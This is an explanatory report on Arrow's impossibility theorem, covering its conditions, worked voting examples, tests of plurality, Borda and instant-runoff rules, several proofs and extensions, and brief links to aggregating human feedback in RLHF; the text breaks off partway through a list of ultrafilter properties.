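# Arrow's impossibility theorem, its conditions and the routes around it

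## What is to be combined and what has to come out

Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that combine several people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. The American economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1950 and expanded it the next year into a book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*. He proved that no such rule can accept every combination of rankings, rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, compare any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. The theorem founded modern social choice theory, the study of how groups should decide based on their members' preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field's influence through economics, political science and philosophy and, more recently, computer science and biology.

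### The parts of the problem

The problem involves a group of people and a set of alternatives that the group has to rank or choose from. Maskin (2019), in *The Economics of Kenneth J. Arrow*, gives some examples. When a town decides whether to build a bridge, the citizens are the group, and building and not building are the alternatives. When some children have a jug of milk and a plate of cookies to share, every way of dividing the food is an alternative. Another example is a committee that has to elect its chair. In each case, the group can choose only one alternative.

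Each person ranks the alternatives from better to worse, possibly with ties. In his 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow assumed that each person's ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any alternatives x and y, the person prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a person who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z. Three alternatives can be ranked in six ways without ties, or thirteen if ties are allowed. Arrow did not restrict the reasons for a ranking. One citizen may rank the alternatives by what she gets out of each, another by how equal incomes would be.

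A profile is a list of rankings, one for each person. An aggregation rule assigns a group preference to every profile it accepts. When that preference is a ranking, it is called the group ranking. (Arrow called the rule a "social welfare function", and the literature often calls the group ranking a "social ordering".) Arrow's definition of the rule required the group preference to be complete and transitive, like a person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) treats this as a separate requirement. That is more convenient, because majority voting then counts as an aggregation rule and one can ask whether the group preference it produces is a ranking.

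Arrow wanted a rule that covers many profiles, even though a group has only one set of preferences at a time, because people look for a procedure before they know what the preferences are. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes changed there would be a new world and a new order, and no reason to expect the change in the order to correspond to the change in the world. His objection has some force against conditions that tie the group ranking at one profile to the group ranking at another, and the theorem relies on such a condition. It has little force against the idea of a rule, since anyone who drafts an election law commits a group to an answer for ballots that nobody has yet seen.

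### Why Arrow used rankings alone

A ranking is ordinal, so it records which of two alternatives a person prefers but not by how much. Arrow left out strength of preference on purpose, partly because it is hard to measure, according to Maskin's reconstruction of his reasoning. A voter can rate an alternative 4 out of 5, but it is hard to say what observation would show that its worth to her is 4 and not 3. The amount she would pay for it might show this, but then money is also at stake, and the original list of alternatives was incomplete.

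The other part was interpersonal comparability, the possibility of weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Even if we could reliably measure each person's strength of preference on a separate scale, adding up the numbers would require a common unit, and Arrow doubted that any experiment could test a claim like "This hurts me more than it hurts you". His doubt was common among economists. Lionel Robbins had argued in the 1930s that such comparisons have no objective validity, and Suzumura's (2002) *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Social Choice and Welfare* describes how by the end of that decade economists were looking for a way to judge policies without them.

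Rankings alone don't show whether a narrow majority cares only slightly and the minority a great deal. A designer who accepts only rankings also can't add up everyone's welfare, as utilitarians do, or judge alternatives by how the worst-off person fares, as John Rawls proposed. The report later covers whether to collect utilities or grades instead.

### Eleven voters and four rules

Suppose that 11 voters have to rank three alternatives, A, B and C, and that their profile is this:

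| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes many rules one could apply to such ballots, but four are enough here.

Plurality counts only first places. Instant runoff, also known as the Hare rule, chooses the alternative that more than half the voters put first. If there is none, it strikes out the alternative with the fewest first places, moves those ballots to the next name on them and counts again. The Borda count gives points by position, in this case 2 for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, and orders the alternatives by their totals. Pairwise majority compares the alternatives two at a time to find which one more voters prefer.

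| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 5, B 4, C 2 | A first |
| Instant runoff | C drops out; its 2 ballots go to A, which beats B by 7 to 4 | A elected |
| Borda count | B 13, A 12, C 8 | B first |
| Pairwise majority | A over B by 7 to 4, B over C by 9 to 2, C over A by 6 to 5 | No ranking |

The Borda count puts B above A even though seven of the eleven voters prefer A to B. With these points, an alternative's Borda total equals the number of votes it gets across all its pairwise contests. B gets 4 votes against A and 9 against C, for a total of 13, while A gets 7 against B and 5 against C, for a total of 12. B's large win over C therefore outweighs its defeat by A. Plurality takes no account of the fact that four voters put A last.

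Voting rules can elect different candidates even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which plurality elects A, although 13 voters rank A last. Candidate C beats every other candidate in a pairwise vote, which makes C the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count elects B, by 44 points to C's 38. Electing B and electing C both have serious defenders, and their dispute goes back to the eighteenth century.

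### What the cycle shows

Among the 11 voters there is no Condorcet winner. Seven prefer A to B, nine prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A, so whichever alternative is ranked first, a majority would prefer another. This pattern is known as a majority cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785, and it is called Condorcet's paradox or the paradox of voting. Three voters are enough to produce it, with every majority 2 to 1, if one ranks A over B over C, one B over C over A, and one C over A over B.

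All eleven voters in the example have complete and transitive rankings. The inconsistency arises when their votes are counted, because the majorities are different sets of voters. The seven who prefer A to B are the group of five and the group of two. The nine who prefer B to C are the group of five and the group of four. Only the group of five holds both preferences, so only they must prefer A to C by transitivity, and five is not a majority of eleven. The other six all prefer C to A. Any two majorities share at least one member, but the members they share need not form a majority.

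Majority voting produces a consistent ranking for some profiles. If the two voters who put C first had put B second and A last, majorities would have ranked B over C over A. Arrow claimed only that some preferences, if people held them, would lead majority voting to an inconsistent result. But he thought this made the method unsatisfactory, unless one could rule out such preferences in advance.

When majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. Legislatures commonly vote on proposals in pairs, with the winner of each vote facing the next proposal. If the 11 voters start with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. The same ballots, honestly cast, can elect any of the three. Arrow saw a pure example in how the United States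 Congress of his day handled school-aid bills, where the alternatives were no federal aid, aid for public schools only, and aid for both public and parochial schools.

### Arrow's change of approach

Scholars compared voting rules long before Arrow. Jean-Charles de Borda presented his points method to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, and Condorcet took it as a challenge to his own pairwise comparisons. The Academy elected its members by Borda's method until 1800, when, according to Suzumura, Napoleon Bonaparte, then a new member, attacked it. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, worked on the subject in the 1870s, apparently without having read Borda or Condorcet, and Duncan Black took it up again in the 1940s. All of them studied how particular procedures behaved. Arrow did not know of Condorcet's work when he began, and found the cycle independently.

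Arrow's new step was to list properties that one might want an aggregation rule to have, and to ask which rules have all of them. Suzumura shows why this was such an advance by counting the rules in the smallest interesting case. Two people and three alternatives, with no ties allowed, give 6 × 6 = 36 profiles. A rule may assign any of six group rankings to each profile, so there are 6³⁶ possible rules, or roughly 10²⁸. For 11 voters, the number of rules has about 282 million digits. Trying four rules on one profile, as above, can show that they disagree, but not whether some untried rule would do better. An argument from properties covers every rule at once, including those that nobody has thought of. Arrow regarded the properties as value judgements that others were free to dispute, and many people have disputed them.

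### What a designer has to settle first

Arrow's framework takes the people and the alternatives as given. Someone designing a real rule has to specify both, and the theorem is no help with either.

Deciding who counts involves choosing both which people to include and which of their preferences. Most of us feel that some preferences concern things that are none of a person's business. Arrow pointed out that there is no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own land and his distaste for other people's religion on another continent. Counting the first and disregarding the second is a value judgement, which someone has to make before the aggregation begins. The same decisions arise for AI systems that learn from human feedback. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists among them who the stakeholders are, which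 people should give the feedback, and how developers should collect and weigh it. A company can easily make these decisions by accident, since hiring whoever is available to judge a language model's outputs in effect decides who counts. When those judges disagree about what is desirable, the objective that the model learns is already an aggregate of their views, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes.

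The list of alternatives matters just as much. In the town that Maskin describes, 65% of citizens prefer doing nothing to building a bridge, so a vote between the two gives a clear result. Then someone proposes a tunnel. Now 35% rank bridge over tunnel over nothing, 33% tunnel over nothing over bridge, and 32% nothing over bridge over tunnel. The tunnel beats doing nothing by 68 to 32, the bridge beats the tunnel by 67 to 33, and doing nothing still beats the bridge, so the majorities cycle. With two alternatives, majority voting always yields a ranking (a tie, at worst), so a designer who can honestly reduce a decision to two options does not need the rest of the theory, though often the reduction only hides the choice of which two options to keep.

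A rule may produce a single winner, a shortlist or a full ranking, and Arrow required a full ranking. His fellow economist James Buchanan questioned whether a society should be expected to be rational in the way a person is, but Arrow's reason was more practical than that criticism suggests. He had in mind a group that chooses repeatedly from an agenda (the set of alternatives available on the occasion) that changes unpredictably. With a full ranking, the group can take the highest alternative available each time. A committee electing a chair for one term from willing candidates needs only a winner. If it is hiring, it needs at least a second and a third name in order, because its first choice may turn the job down.

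Some designs determine what kind of output is needed without anyone deliberately choosing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, developers use people's comparisons to train a reward model, a function that gives each response a score, and then train the AI to produce responses that score highly. Because scores put responses in order, a developer who trains a single reward model on many people's comparisons has asked for a group ranking that also covers responses nobody has written yet.

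## Testing a rule against Arrow's conditions

Anyone proposing a rule for producing group rankings can check it against Arrow's conditions before a vote is held. The check requires exact statements of the conditions, because several are easy to confuse with stronger or weaker ones.

Let X be the set of alternatives, with people numbered from 1 to n. x Rᵢ y means that person i finds x at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y means that she strictly prefers x to y. A rule f turns a profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) into a group preference R, whose strict part is P. A prime marks a second profile and the group preference that f assigns to it.

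| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | f has a value for every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of rankings of X | The rule accepts every possible profile |
| Group ordering | At every accepted profile, R is complete and transitive | The group preference is always a ranking |
| Weak Pareto | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group |
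| Independence | If, for every i, x Rᵢ y ⇔ x Rᵢ′ y and y Rᵢ x ⇔ y Rᵢ′ x, then x R y ⇔ x R′ y | The group's comparison of x and y depends on no individual preferences except those between x and y |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no i such that, at every accepted profile and for all x and y, x Pᵢ y implies x P y | No one person's strict preferences always become the group's |

Arrow's theorem is that if X has at least three alternatives and the number of people is finite, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

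Many authors count four conditions, because Arrow made group ordering part of the definition of a rule. The 1950 paper lists five, but a different five. In place of weak Pareto, it has positive association and non-imposition. Positive association requires that if x rises in some people's rankings and nothing else changes, x still beats whatever it beat before. Non-imposition forbids a rule to put x at least level with y whatever people think. Weak Pareto follows from these two conditions and independence. By non-imposition, the group prefers x to y in some profile. If everyone then moves x to the top of their ranking, the group still prefers x to y, by positive association. By independence, the group therefore prefers x to y in every profile where everyone does, wherever the other alternatives stand.

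### Running the tests

One counterexample profile is enough to show that a rule violates unrestricted domain, group ordering or weak Pareto, while independence takes a pair of profiles. Proving that a rule satisfies a condition takes a general argument, because there are soon too many profiles to check one by one. Three voters ranking three alternatives, with ties allowed, have 13³ = 2,197 possible profiles, and 11 voters ranking the same alternatives have about 1.8 trillion.

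Non-dictatorship, by contrast, can be proved by example. A dictator gets his way at every profile, so a tester can show that a rule has no dictator by finding, for each voter, one profile at which the group ranking overrides him. If the rule treats all voters alike, a single profile that overrides one voter is enough. Suppose ten voters rank B over A over C, and an eleventh ranks A over B over C. Majority, plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff all rank B above A, overriding the eleventh voter.

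Ballots with ties are a good test of unrestricted domain. Plurality needs a convention for a voter who ranks A and B joint first, such as splitting her vote between them. The Borda count can give each tied alternative the average of the points for the places they share.

Plurality and the Borda count pass group ordering because they give each alternative a numerical score. Instant runoff, as usually described, only finds a winner. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gets a ranking from it by placing each alternative above those eliminated earlier. Pairwise majority fails group ordering because the 11 voters (5 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB) produce a majority cycle. Maskin instead classifies this as a failure of unrestricted domain. He defines a rule as producing rankings, so majority rule is undefined for any profile with a majority cycle. Two reviewers can therefore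 report different failures for majority rule without disagreeing about how it behaves.

A test of weak Pareto uses profiles where all voters agree about some pair. If all 11 voters have ABC, the Borda totals are 22, 11 and 0. The Borda count passes because an alternative that stands higher than another on every ballot gets more points from each one. Plurality gives A 11 votes and the others none, so B and C tie although everyone prefers B. Maskin sets this aside as a small qualification. That is fair for an election, since a plurality winner has at least one first place, so no rival can be ranked above it on every ballot. It is less fair for a shortlist, where the lower places matter. Instant runoff has a similar problem, because B and C tie for elimination. Breaking such ties by Borda totals fixes both rules.

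Independence requires two profiles in which every voter has the same opinion of A against B. Start from the 11 voters and move only C:

| Rule | Who switches | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 4 voters, from BCA to BAC | B 13, A 12 | A 16, B 13 |
| Plurality | 2 voters, from ABC to CAB | A 5, B 4 | B 4, A 3 |
| Instant runoff | The same 2 voters | B drops out before A | A drops out before B |

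No voter has changed her mind about A and B. The four voters who demote C still prefer B to A, but their switch gives A four extra points. The two voters who turn to C still prefer A to B. Under plurality, A loses their votes. Under instant runoff, A now has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and B then beats C by 7 to 4. Pairwise majority passes because it compares A and B by counting only voters' preferences between those two. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether a good rule ought to pass.

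Arrow's independence condition applies only when each person ranks x and y the same way in both profiles, including any indifference. Some statements of independence require only that the same people find x at least as good as y in both, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out is a more demanding condition. For example, a rule might adopt a reform if everyone prefers it to the status quo, but keep the status quo if everyone is indifferent. Everyone finds the reform at least as good in both cases, so the rule fails the misstated test. It can still satisfy Arrow's condition, because preference and indifference are different opinions.

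### The results

The table below adds three rules to the four already tested. One is majority voting that gives no result when the majorities fail to form a ranking. Another is a fixed ranking, which puts A over B over C whatever the ballots. The third is a dictatorship, which copies voter 1's ballot.

| Rule | Unrestricted domain | Group ordering | Weak Pareto | Independence | Non-dictatorship |
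|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise majority, refusing cycles | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plurality | Yes | Yes | Not without a tie-break | No | Yes |
| Borda count | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instant runoff | Yes | Yes | Depends on the tie-break | No | Yes |
| Fixed ranking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

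Every condition is therefore needed for the theorem, since dropping any one of them allows some rule to satisfy the rest. Majority voting does so if group ordering is dropped, and the Borda count does if independence is dropped. If unrestricted domain is dropped, majority voting works on a limited set of profiles. A law that refused awkward ballots would be useless, however, so a serious version has to show that voters will not cast them. The other two rules are unattractive, because the dictatorship ignores everyone but voter 1 and the fixed ranking ignores everyone. Arrow linked a fixed ranking to the Platonic belief in a social good that exists independently of what people want.

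A reviewer can also use the theorem to check a new proposal. If the proposal seems to pass all five tests, somebody has made a mistake, and it should be possible to find a profile that exposes it. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, proves the theorem this way, by showing that for any non-dictatorial rule, a simple procedure will find a profile that produces a contradiction.

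### Two conditions that are easy to misread

An Arrow dictator need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a conformist who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever is nearest. He sits on a committee of three that votes by pairwise majority. At every profile that can arise, his ranking matches his neighbour's, so whatever he strictly prefers gets two votes out of three, which makes him the dictator by Arrow's definition. The example depends on a restricted domain. With an unrestricted one, a dictator also prevails at profiles where everyone else wants the opposite, which is closer to the word's ordinary meaning.

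Non-dictatorship also allows very unequal votes. Suppose a Borda count counts one of the 11 ballots nine times. If that ballot is ABC and the other ten are BAC, B still beats A by 29 points to 28, so the privileged voter is not a dictator. Equal votes require anonymity, meaning that the result stays the same when voters exchange ballots.

Unrestricted domain concerns the variety of people's preferences, not the variety of alternatives. A rule that works only for two candidates, or only for three particular candidates, can therefore satisfy it. The theorem still applies to an election law, which must work for many slates, because a method that cannot meet the conditions for one slate cannot meet them for every slate.

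### Arrow's reasons, and some doubts

Arrow argued for unrestricted domain on the ground that a rule's designer does not know people's preferences. He accepted that a designer who does know something about them can require the rule to handle fewer profiles. For example, when people divide a pie and each cares only about his own slice, nobody will rank a smaller slice for himself above a larger one, so the rule need not handle profiles in which someone does. The 1950 version of the condition covered only profiles that were admissible given what the designer already knew.

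Assuming that people are selfish is not enough to escape the theorem. Arrow imagined two selfish people sharing ten units of each of two goods, with three possible divisions. Person 1 gets five units of the first good and one of the second, or four and two, or three and three, and person 2 gets the rest. Moving from one division to the next gives each person more of one good and less of the other, so knowing that both are selfish does not tell us how either ranks the three divisions. Every combination of rankings is therefore still possible, and the theorem needs only three alternatives that people may rank in any way. To escape it, a designer has to know something that rules out the profiles that lead to the impossibility.

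Arrow thought weak Pareto beyond dispute except perhaps "on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want", but the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disputed it. If everyone prefers one option to another, weak Pareto ranks it higher regardless of people's motives, their rights or how equal the outcome is. Sen held that this might be too strong a requirement on moral grounds. He also proved that weak Pareto and unrestricted domain together conflict with giving each person a private sphere in which her own preferences prevail. These doubts matter little to a committee electing its chair, but much more to anyone using a rule to judge whole states of society.

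### Two alternatives

The theorem does not apply when there are only two alternatives, and pairwise majority then meets all five conditions. Independence holds trivially because there is no third alternative for the comparison to depend on. The mathematician Kenneth May showed in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that meets four conditions. The rule must give exactly one answer at every profile (x, y or a tie), treat voters alike, treat the alternatives alike (neutrality) and be positively responsive, meaning that if x is winning or tied and a voter moves towards x, then x wins.

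Hansen (2009) sets out the short proof in *Kenneth O. May*. Because the rule treats voters alike, its result depends only on how many voters prefer x, how many prefer y and how many are indifferent. Suppose equal numbers prefer x and y, and x wins. If everyone's preference is reversed, y must win by neutrality. But the numbers are unchanged, so x must also win, which is a contradiction. Equal numbers therefore give a tie. From a tie, one voter's move towards x makes x the winner, and further moves keep x ahead. By neutrality the same holds for y, so the rule is majority rule.

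Each requirement excludes a rule that satisfies all the others. Counting one person's vote twice violates only equal treatment of voters. Treating anything short of unanimity as a tie violates only positive responsiveness. Requiring a two-thirds majority for x violates only neutrality, and constitutions often include such a rule deliberately to make amendments harder to pass.

May believed that his result also covered more than two alternatives, because a group could work out its overall choice from its choices between pairs. Arrow replied, in a passage that Hansen quotes, that this works only if the pairwise choices are transitive. If a group picks x over y, y over z and z over x, those choices don't determine what it picks from all three. Arrow added that plurality and the Borda count also satisfy May's conditions when there are more than two alternatives. Maskin observes that nearly all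 the common rules reduce to majority rule when there are only two alternatives, so the choice between rules matters only when there are at least three.

### A single fixed profile

Arrow's theorem does not apply to a rule for just one profile either. In 1938 the economist Abram Bergson proposed judging economic policies by a function that assigns a number to every allocation of goods, and Paul Samuelson developed the idea in 1947. According to Igersheim's *The death of welfare economics* (2019), Arrow insisted from the start that his theorem was devastating for this function. Samuelson replied in 1967 that the function needs only one of the 2,197 possible profiles. Independence is a condition on pairs of profiles, so it does not restrict a rule for just one.

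Arrow had noticed something similar in 1950. If there is only one good and each person cares only about getting more of it, each person can rank the distributions in only one way. He found it easy to construct a group ranking without a dictator in this case, by placing distributions with a larger total first and ranking those with equal totals in any fixed order.

Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and independently Robert Parks, published impossibility theorems for a single profile of preferences in 1976, and Robert Pollak gave a cleaner version in 1979. They replaced independence with a form of neutrality that applies within one profile. If each person ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, the group must also rank the two pairs the same way.

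Feldman and Serrano (2008) give a short proof for two people in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. From best to worst, person 1 ranks the options ABC and person 2 ranks them CAB. Both prefer A to B, so the group does too. They disagree about A and C. If the group ranks A above C, person 1 gets his way on a disputed pair, so by neutrality he gets his way on all of them and is a dictator. If it ranks C above A, person 2 is a dictator for the same reason. If it ranks A and C equally, C must be above B because A is above B. Person 2 then gets his way on B and C, so he is again a dictator.

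Theorems of this kind apply only when there is enough disagreement within the profile. Parks's version requires at least 3ⁿ alternatives for n people, or 27 for three people. Feldman and Serrano's version requires only Condorcet's three voters and three alternatives, but it assumes a stronger form of neutrality. A dictator at one profile may also be harmless. If the two CAB voters among the 11 had voted CBA, the majority ranking would have been B over C over A, and each of the four BCA voters would have counted as a dictator merely for agreeing with it.

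Samuelson attacked the neutrality condition with an example in which two people share 100 chocolates and each wants as many as possible. Suppose it is better to take one chocolate from a person who has all 100 and give it to the other. Then the second person's preference has prevailed over the first's, and by neutrality it must prevail again at every further transfer, until the second person has all the chocolates. Feldman and Serrano answer that the group could have called every division equally good, and that majority voting, like any procedure that only counts preferences, is neutral. This is a good defence of neutrality in elections but a weak one when the task is to divide goods, since anyone who finds 100–0 and 50–50 equally good is no longer judging how the goods are distributed.

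The argument over the number of profiles may have been misplaced. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, follow Sen in noting that Samuelson let his one profile be any profile. He therefore wanted a social ranking for every profile, but rejected any condition linking the ranking at one profile to the ranking at another. In Arrow's terms, he kept unrestricted domain and gave up independence.

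Fleurbaey and Mongin give an example of such a function. It uses a reference bundle, such as all the goods available. For each person, it finds the fraction of that bundle she considers exactly as good as her own share, then ranks allocations by the lowest of these fractions. The function treats everyone alike and uses only people's rankings, without comparing utilities. It violates independence because comparing two allocations requires knowing how people rank their shares against fractions of the reference bundle, which may occur in neither allocation. So for someone drafting a rule before she knows people's preferences, the single-profile argument offers no additional way out of Arrow's theorem, only another rule that, like the Borda count, violates independence.

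## Why no rule passes every test

Arrow's theorem has a proof that requires no mathematics beyond comparing rankings. It shows that any rule satisfying unrestricted domain, group ordering, weak Pareto and independence has a dictator, and so violates non-dictatorship.

The proof's main tool is the decisive group. A group of voters, G, is decisive over x against y if the group ranking puts x above y whenever every member of G strictly prefers x to y, whatever the other voters prefer. G is called decisive if this holds for every pair, in both directions. Under majority rule, any six of the 11 voters are decisive. By weak Pareto, all 11 are decisive under any rule that satisfies the conditions. A dictator is a decisive group of one. The proof starts with all the voters and shrinks the decisive group until one person is left.

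### One win gives power over every pair

Suppose that at some profile all members of G prefer A to B, everyone else prefers B to A, and the group ranking puts A above B. Independence then implies that the group ranking puts A above B at every profile where people divide over A and B in this way. The first step is to show that G is decisive over every pair.

Take a third alternative, C, and consider this profile, which the rule must accept because its domain is unrestricted:

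| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G | A over B over C |
| Everyone else | B first, then A and C in any order or tied |

The group ranking puts A above B because G prefers A and everyone else prefers B. It puts B above C by weak Pareto, since everyone prefers B to C. Group ordering requires transitivity, so the group ranking also puts A above C. But the people outside G could rank A and C however they liked, and by independence the group ranking of A and C depends only on how individuals rank those two. So A beats C whenever all members of G prefer A to C, which means that G is decisive over A against C.

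A second profile replaces the other member of the pair:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G | C over A over B |
| Everyone else | A last, with B and C above it in any order or tied |

Here C is above A by weak Pareto, and A is above B as before, so C is above B by transitivity. G is therefore decisive over C against B, again by independence.

So if G has power over a pair, it also has power over any pair formed by replacing one member with a third alternative. Starting from A against B, such replacements give A against C, then B against C, then B against A. Starting again from A against B, they give C against B, then C against A. Together with A against B, these are all six ordered pairs. With more alternatives, the same method gives G power over every other pair.

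One win on one question gives a group control of everything largely because independence makes the result hold at every profile where voters are split the same way on that question. Among the 11 voters (5 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB), the Borda count puts B above A although only four voters prefer B. Under independence, B would rank above A whenever those four preferred B and the other seven preferred A, and the four would therefore prevail on every other pair too. The Borda count gives them no such power, because it violates independence.

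### Every decisive group contains a smaller one

Now suppose that G is decisive and has at least two members. Split it into two parts in any way. The profile needed for this step is the one the 11 voters already have, with G as the nine who prefer B to C:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of G (five voters) | A over B over C |
| Second part of G (four voters) | B over C over A |
| Everyone else (two voters) | C over A over B |

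G is decisive, so the group ranking puts B above C. The group ranking is also complete, so either A is above C or C is at least as good as A.

If A is above C, the five members of the first part of G have prevailed against everyone else, because only they prefer A to C. By the previous step, they are decisive over every pair.

If the social ranking places B above C and C at least as high as A, then by transitivity it places B above A. Only the four members of the second part of G prefer B to A, so they have prevailed against everyone else and are decisive over every pair.

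So one part of G is decisive in either case. The argument does not depend on the numbers, and it still works if G includes everyone and the last row is empty. If we start with all 11 voters and split the decisive group as evenly as possible each time, we get a decisive group of at most six, then three, then two, then one. That last person is a dictator, which completes the proof.

Majority rule escapes at the second case, where it gives up transitivity and produces the familiar cycle.

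*A Unifying Impossibility Theorem* (Man and Takayama, 2012) also starts from a cyclic profile, extends a group's power from one pair to all pairs, and then shrinks the group. Its argument also yields the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that when at least three alternatives can win, only a dictatorship can choose a single winner without ever giving a voter reason to misreport her ranking.

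### The voter who tips the result

Arrow's original proof also used decisiveness. Salvador Barberà later used a pivotal voter instead, someone who can change the result by changing her ballot. Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, shortened the argument by looking for an extremely pivotal voter, who can move an alternative from the bottom of the group ranking to the top by changing only her own ballot.

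His first proof begins with profiles in which every voter ranks B either first or last. The group must then rank B first or last too, even if the voters are evenly split. Suppose it doesn't, so that the group ranks some A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some C. Now suppose every voter moves C above A, leaving B where it is. Because B is at one end of every ballot, no voter's ranking of B against A or C has changed. By independence, the group's rankings of those pairs don't change either, so by transitivity it still ranks A at least as high as C. But every voter now prefers C to A, so weak Pareto requires the group to rank C above A, a contradiction.

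Next, the 11 voters all start with B last and move it to first place one at a time. By weak Pareto, the group ranking has B last at the start and first at the end. So at some voter's move B leaves the bottom of the group ranking, and it must then jump straight to the top. Suppose this happens at the seventh voter's move.

She is a dictator over any pair that does not include B. Suppose she ranks A over B over C, the six voters before her put B first, and the four after her put B last. Everyone else may order A and C as they like. Each voter's preference between A and B is the same as just before her move, when B was last in the group ranking, so the group ranks A above B. Each voter's preference between B and C is the same as just after her move, when B was first, so the group ranks B above C. The group therefore ranks A above C, and by independence it does so whenever she prefers A to C.

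That leaves the pairs that include B. If we repeat the argument with C in B's place, we find a voter who is a dictator over A against B. This dictator must be the seventh voter, because her move changed the group's ranking of A and B while everyone else's ballot stayed the same.

If 11 voters switch to B one at a time under majority rule, the sixth decides the result. This is harmless because someone else would be sixth in a different order. Under Arrow's conditions, the same person decides the result in every order.

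### Building the cycle directly

A proof that ends with a dictator can seem remote from real voting rules, because designers are unlikely to propose a dictatorship. When a rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence and has no dictator, D'Antoni's procedure instead finds a contradiction in the form of a cycle.

He assumes three alternatives and no ties. By independence, the rule then amounts to three separate votes: A against B, B against C, and C against A. He shows that some profile gives a cycle unless all three votes follow the same rule and reversing everyone's preference reverses the result. The rule can then be described by a list of winning sets, the sets of voters who prevail when everyone else opposes them.

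With three voters there are more than 10¹⁶⁸ rules, but these requirements leave only eight such lists. Three are dictatorships, one is majority rule, and one is minority rule, under which a lone dissenter beats the other two. In each of the remaining three, a particular voter always loses unless all three voters agree. D'Antoni gives a profile that produces a cycle for each of the five lists without a dictator. With 11 voters the number of lists has 308 digits, so he needs a general method.

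Suppose a winning set W has two or more members and contains no smaller winning set. Suppose also that everyone in W prefers C to A, everyone outside W prefers A to C, and W is divided into two parts. One part joins the outsiders in preferring A to B, and the other joins them in preferring B to C. Each of these coalitions wins, because only the other part of W opposes it and neither part is a winning set. So the group prefers C to A, A to B and B to C. The profile of the 11 voters is an example under majority rule, where W is the six voters who prefer C to A, split into the two CAB voters and the four BCA voters.

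If W is a single voter who is not a dictator, some other winning set leaves her out. D'Antoni generated a rule for seven voters at random and found that voter 5 could win alone and that voters 4 and 7 could win together. Suppose voter 5 ranks C over A over B, voters 4 and 7 rank B over C over A, and the other four rank C over B over A. Voter 5 gets A ranked over B, voters 4 and 7 get B ranked over C, and everyone prefers C to A.

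Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend this proof to rankings with ties. They also show that some profile gives a cycle through all the alternatives, however many there are. This matters because a cycle among three alternatives could leave a fourth as a clear winner. Their construction can be used to add an alternative D to the running example:

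| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A over D over B over C |
| 4 | B over C over D over A |
| 2 | C over A over D over B |

A beats D by 7 to 4, D beats B by 7 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 5. These majorities form a cycle, so they give no basis for ranking any alternative first or last.

### What is left without weak Pareto

Giving up weak Pareto gains little, as Robert Wilson showed in 1972. Tanaka (2003) states the result in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*. Suppose that a rule satisfies unrestricted domain, group ordering and independence, and that it does not fix a strict order between any two alternatives in advance. Then either it ties all the alternatives at every profile, or it has a dictator or an inverse dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group always reverses.

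More rules are possible if some orders are fixed in advance. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, gives the complete list of possible rules for rankings without ties. Each rule divides the alternatives into blocks and ranks the blocks in a fixed order, regardless of the ballots. Within a block of three or more alternatives, one voter is a dictator or an inverse dictator. Within a block of two, the voters may decide by any method that doesn't always give the same answer.

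For example, a charter could always rank two safety measures above two amenities and let majorities order the alternatives within each pair. With an odd number of voters and no ties on the ballots, this rule always produces a ranking, satisfies independence and has no dictator. But it ranks a safety measure above an amenity even when every voter prefers the amenity. That might be acceptable if there are good reasons for the fixed order, but the voters then decide only the order within each pair.

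### Infinite populations and invisible dictators

The shrinking argument requires a finite number of people. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that with infinitely many people, some rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. In 1972, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained why by describing the decisive groups under any rule that satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship.

They form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter. *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) defines it as a family of sets with four properties, given here for sets of people:

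1. The empty set is not in the family.
2. The set of all people is in it.
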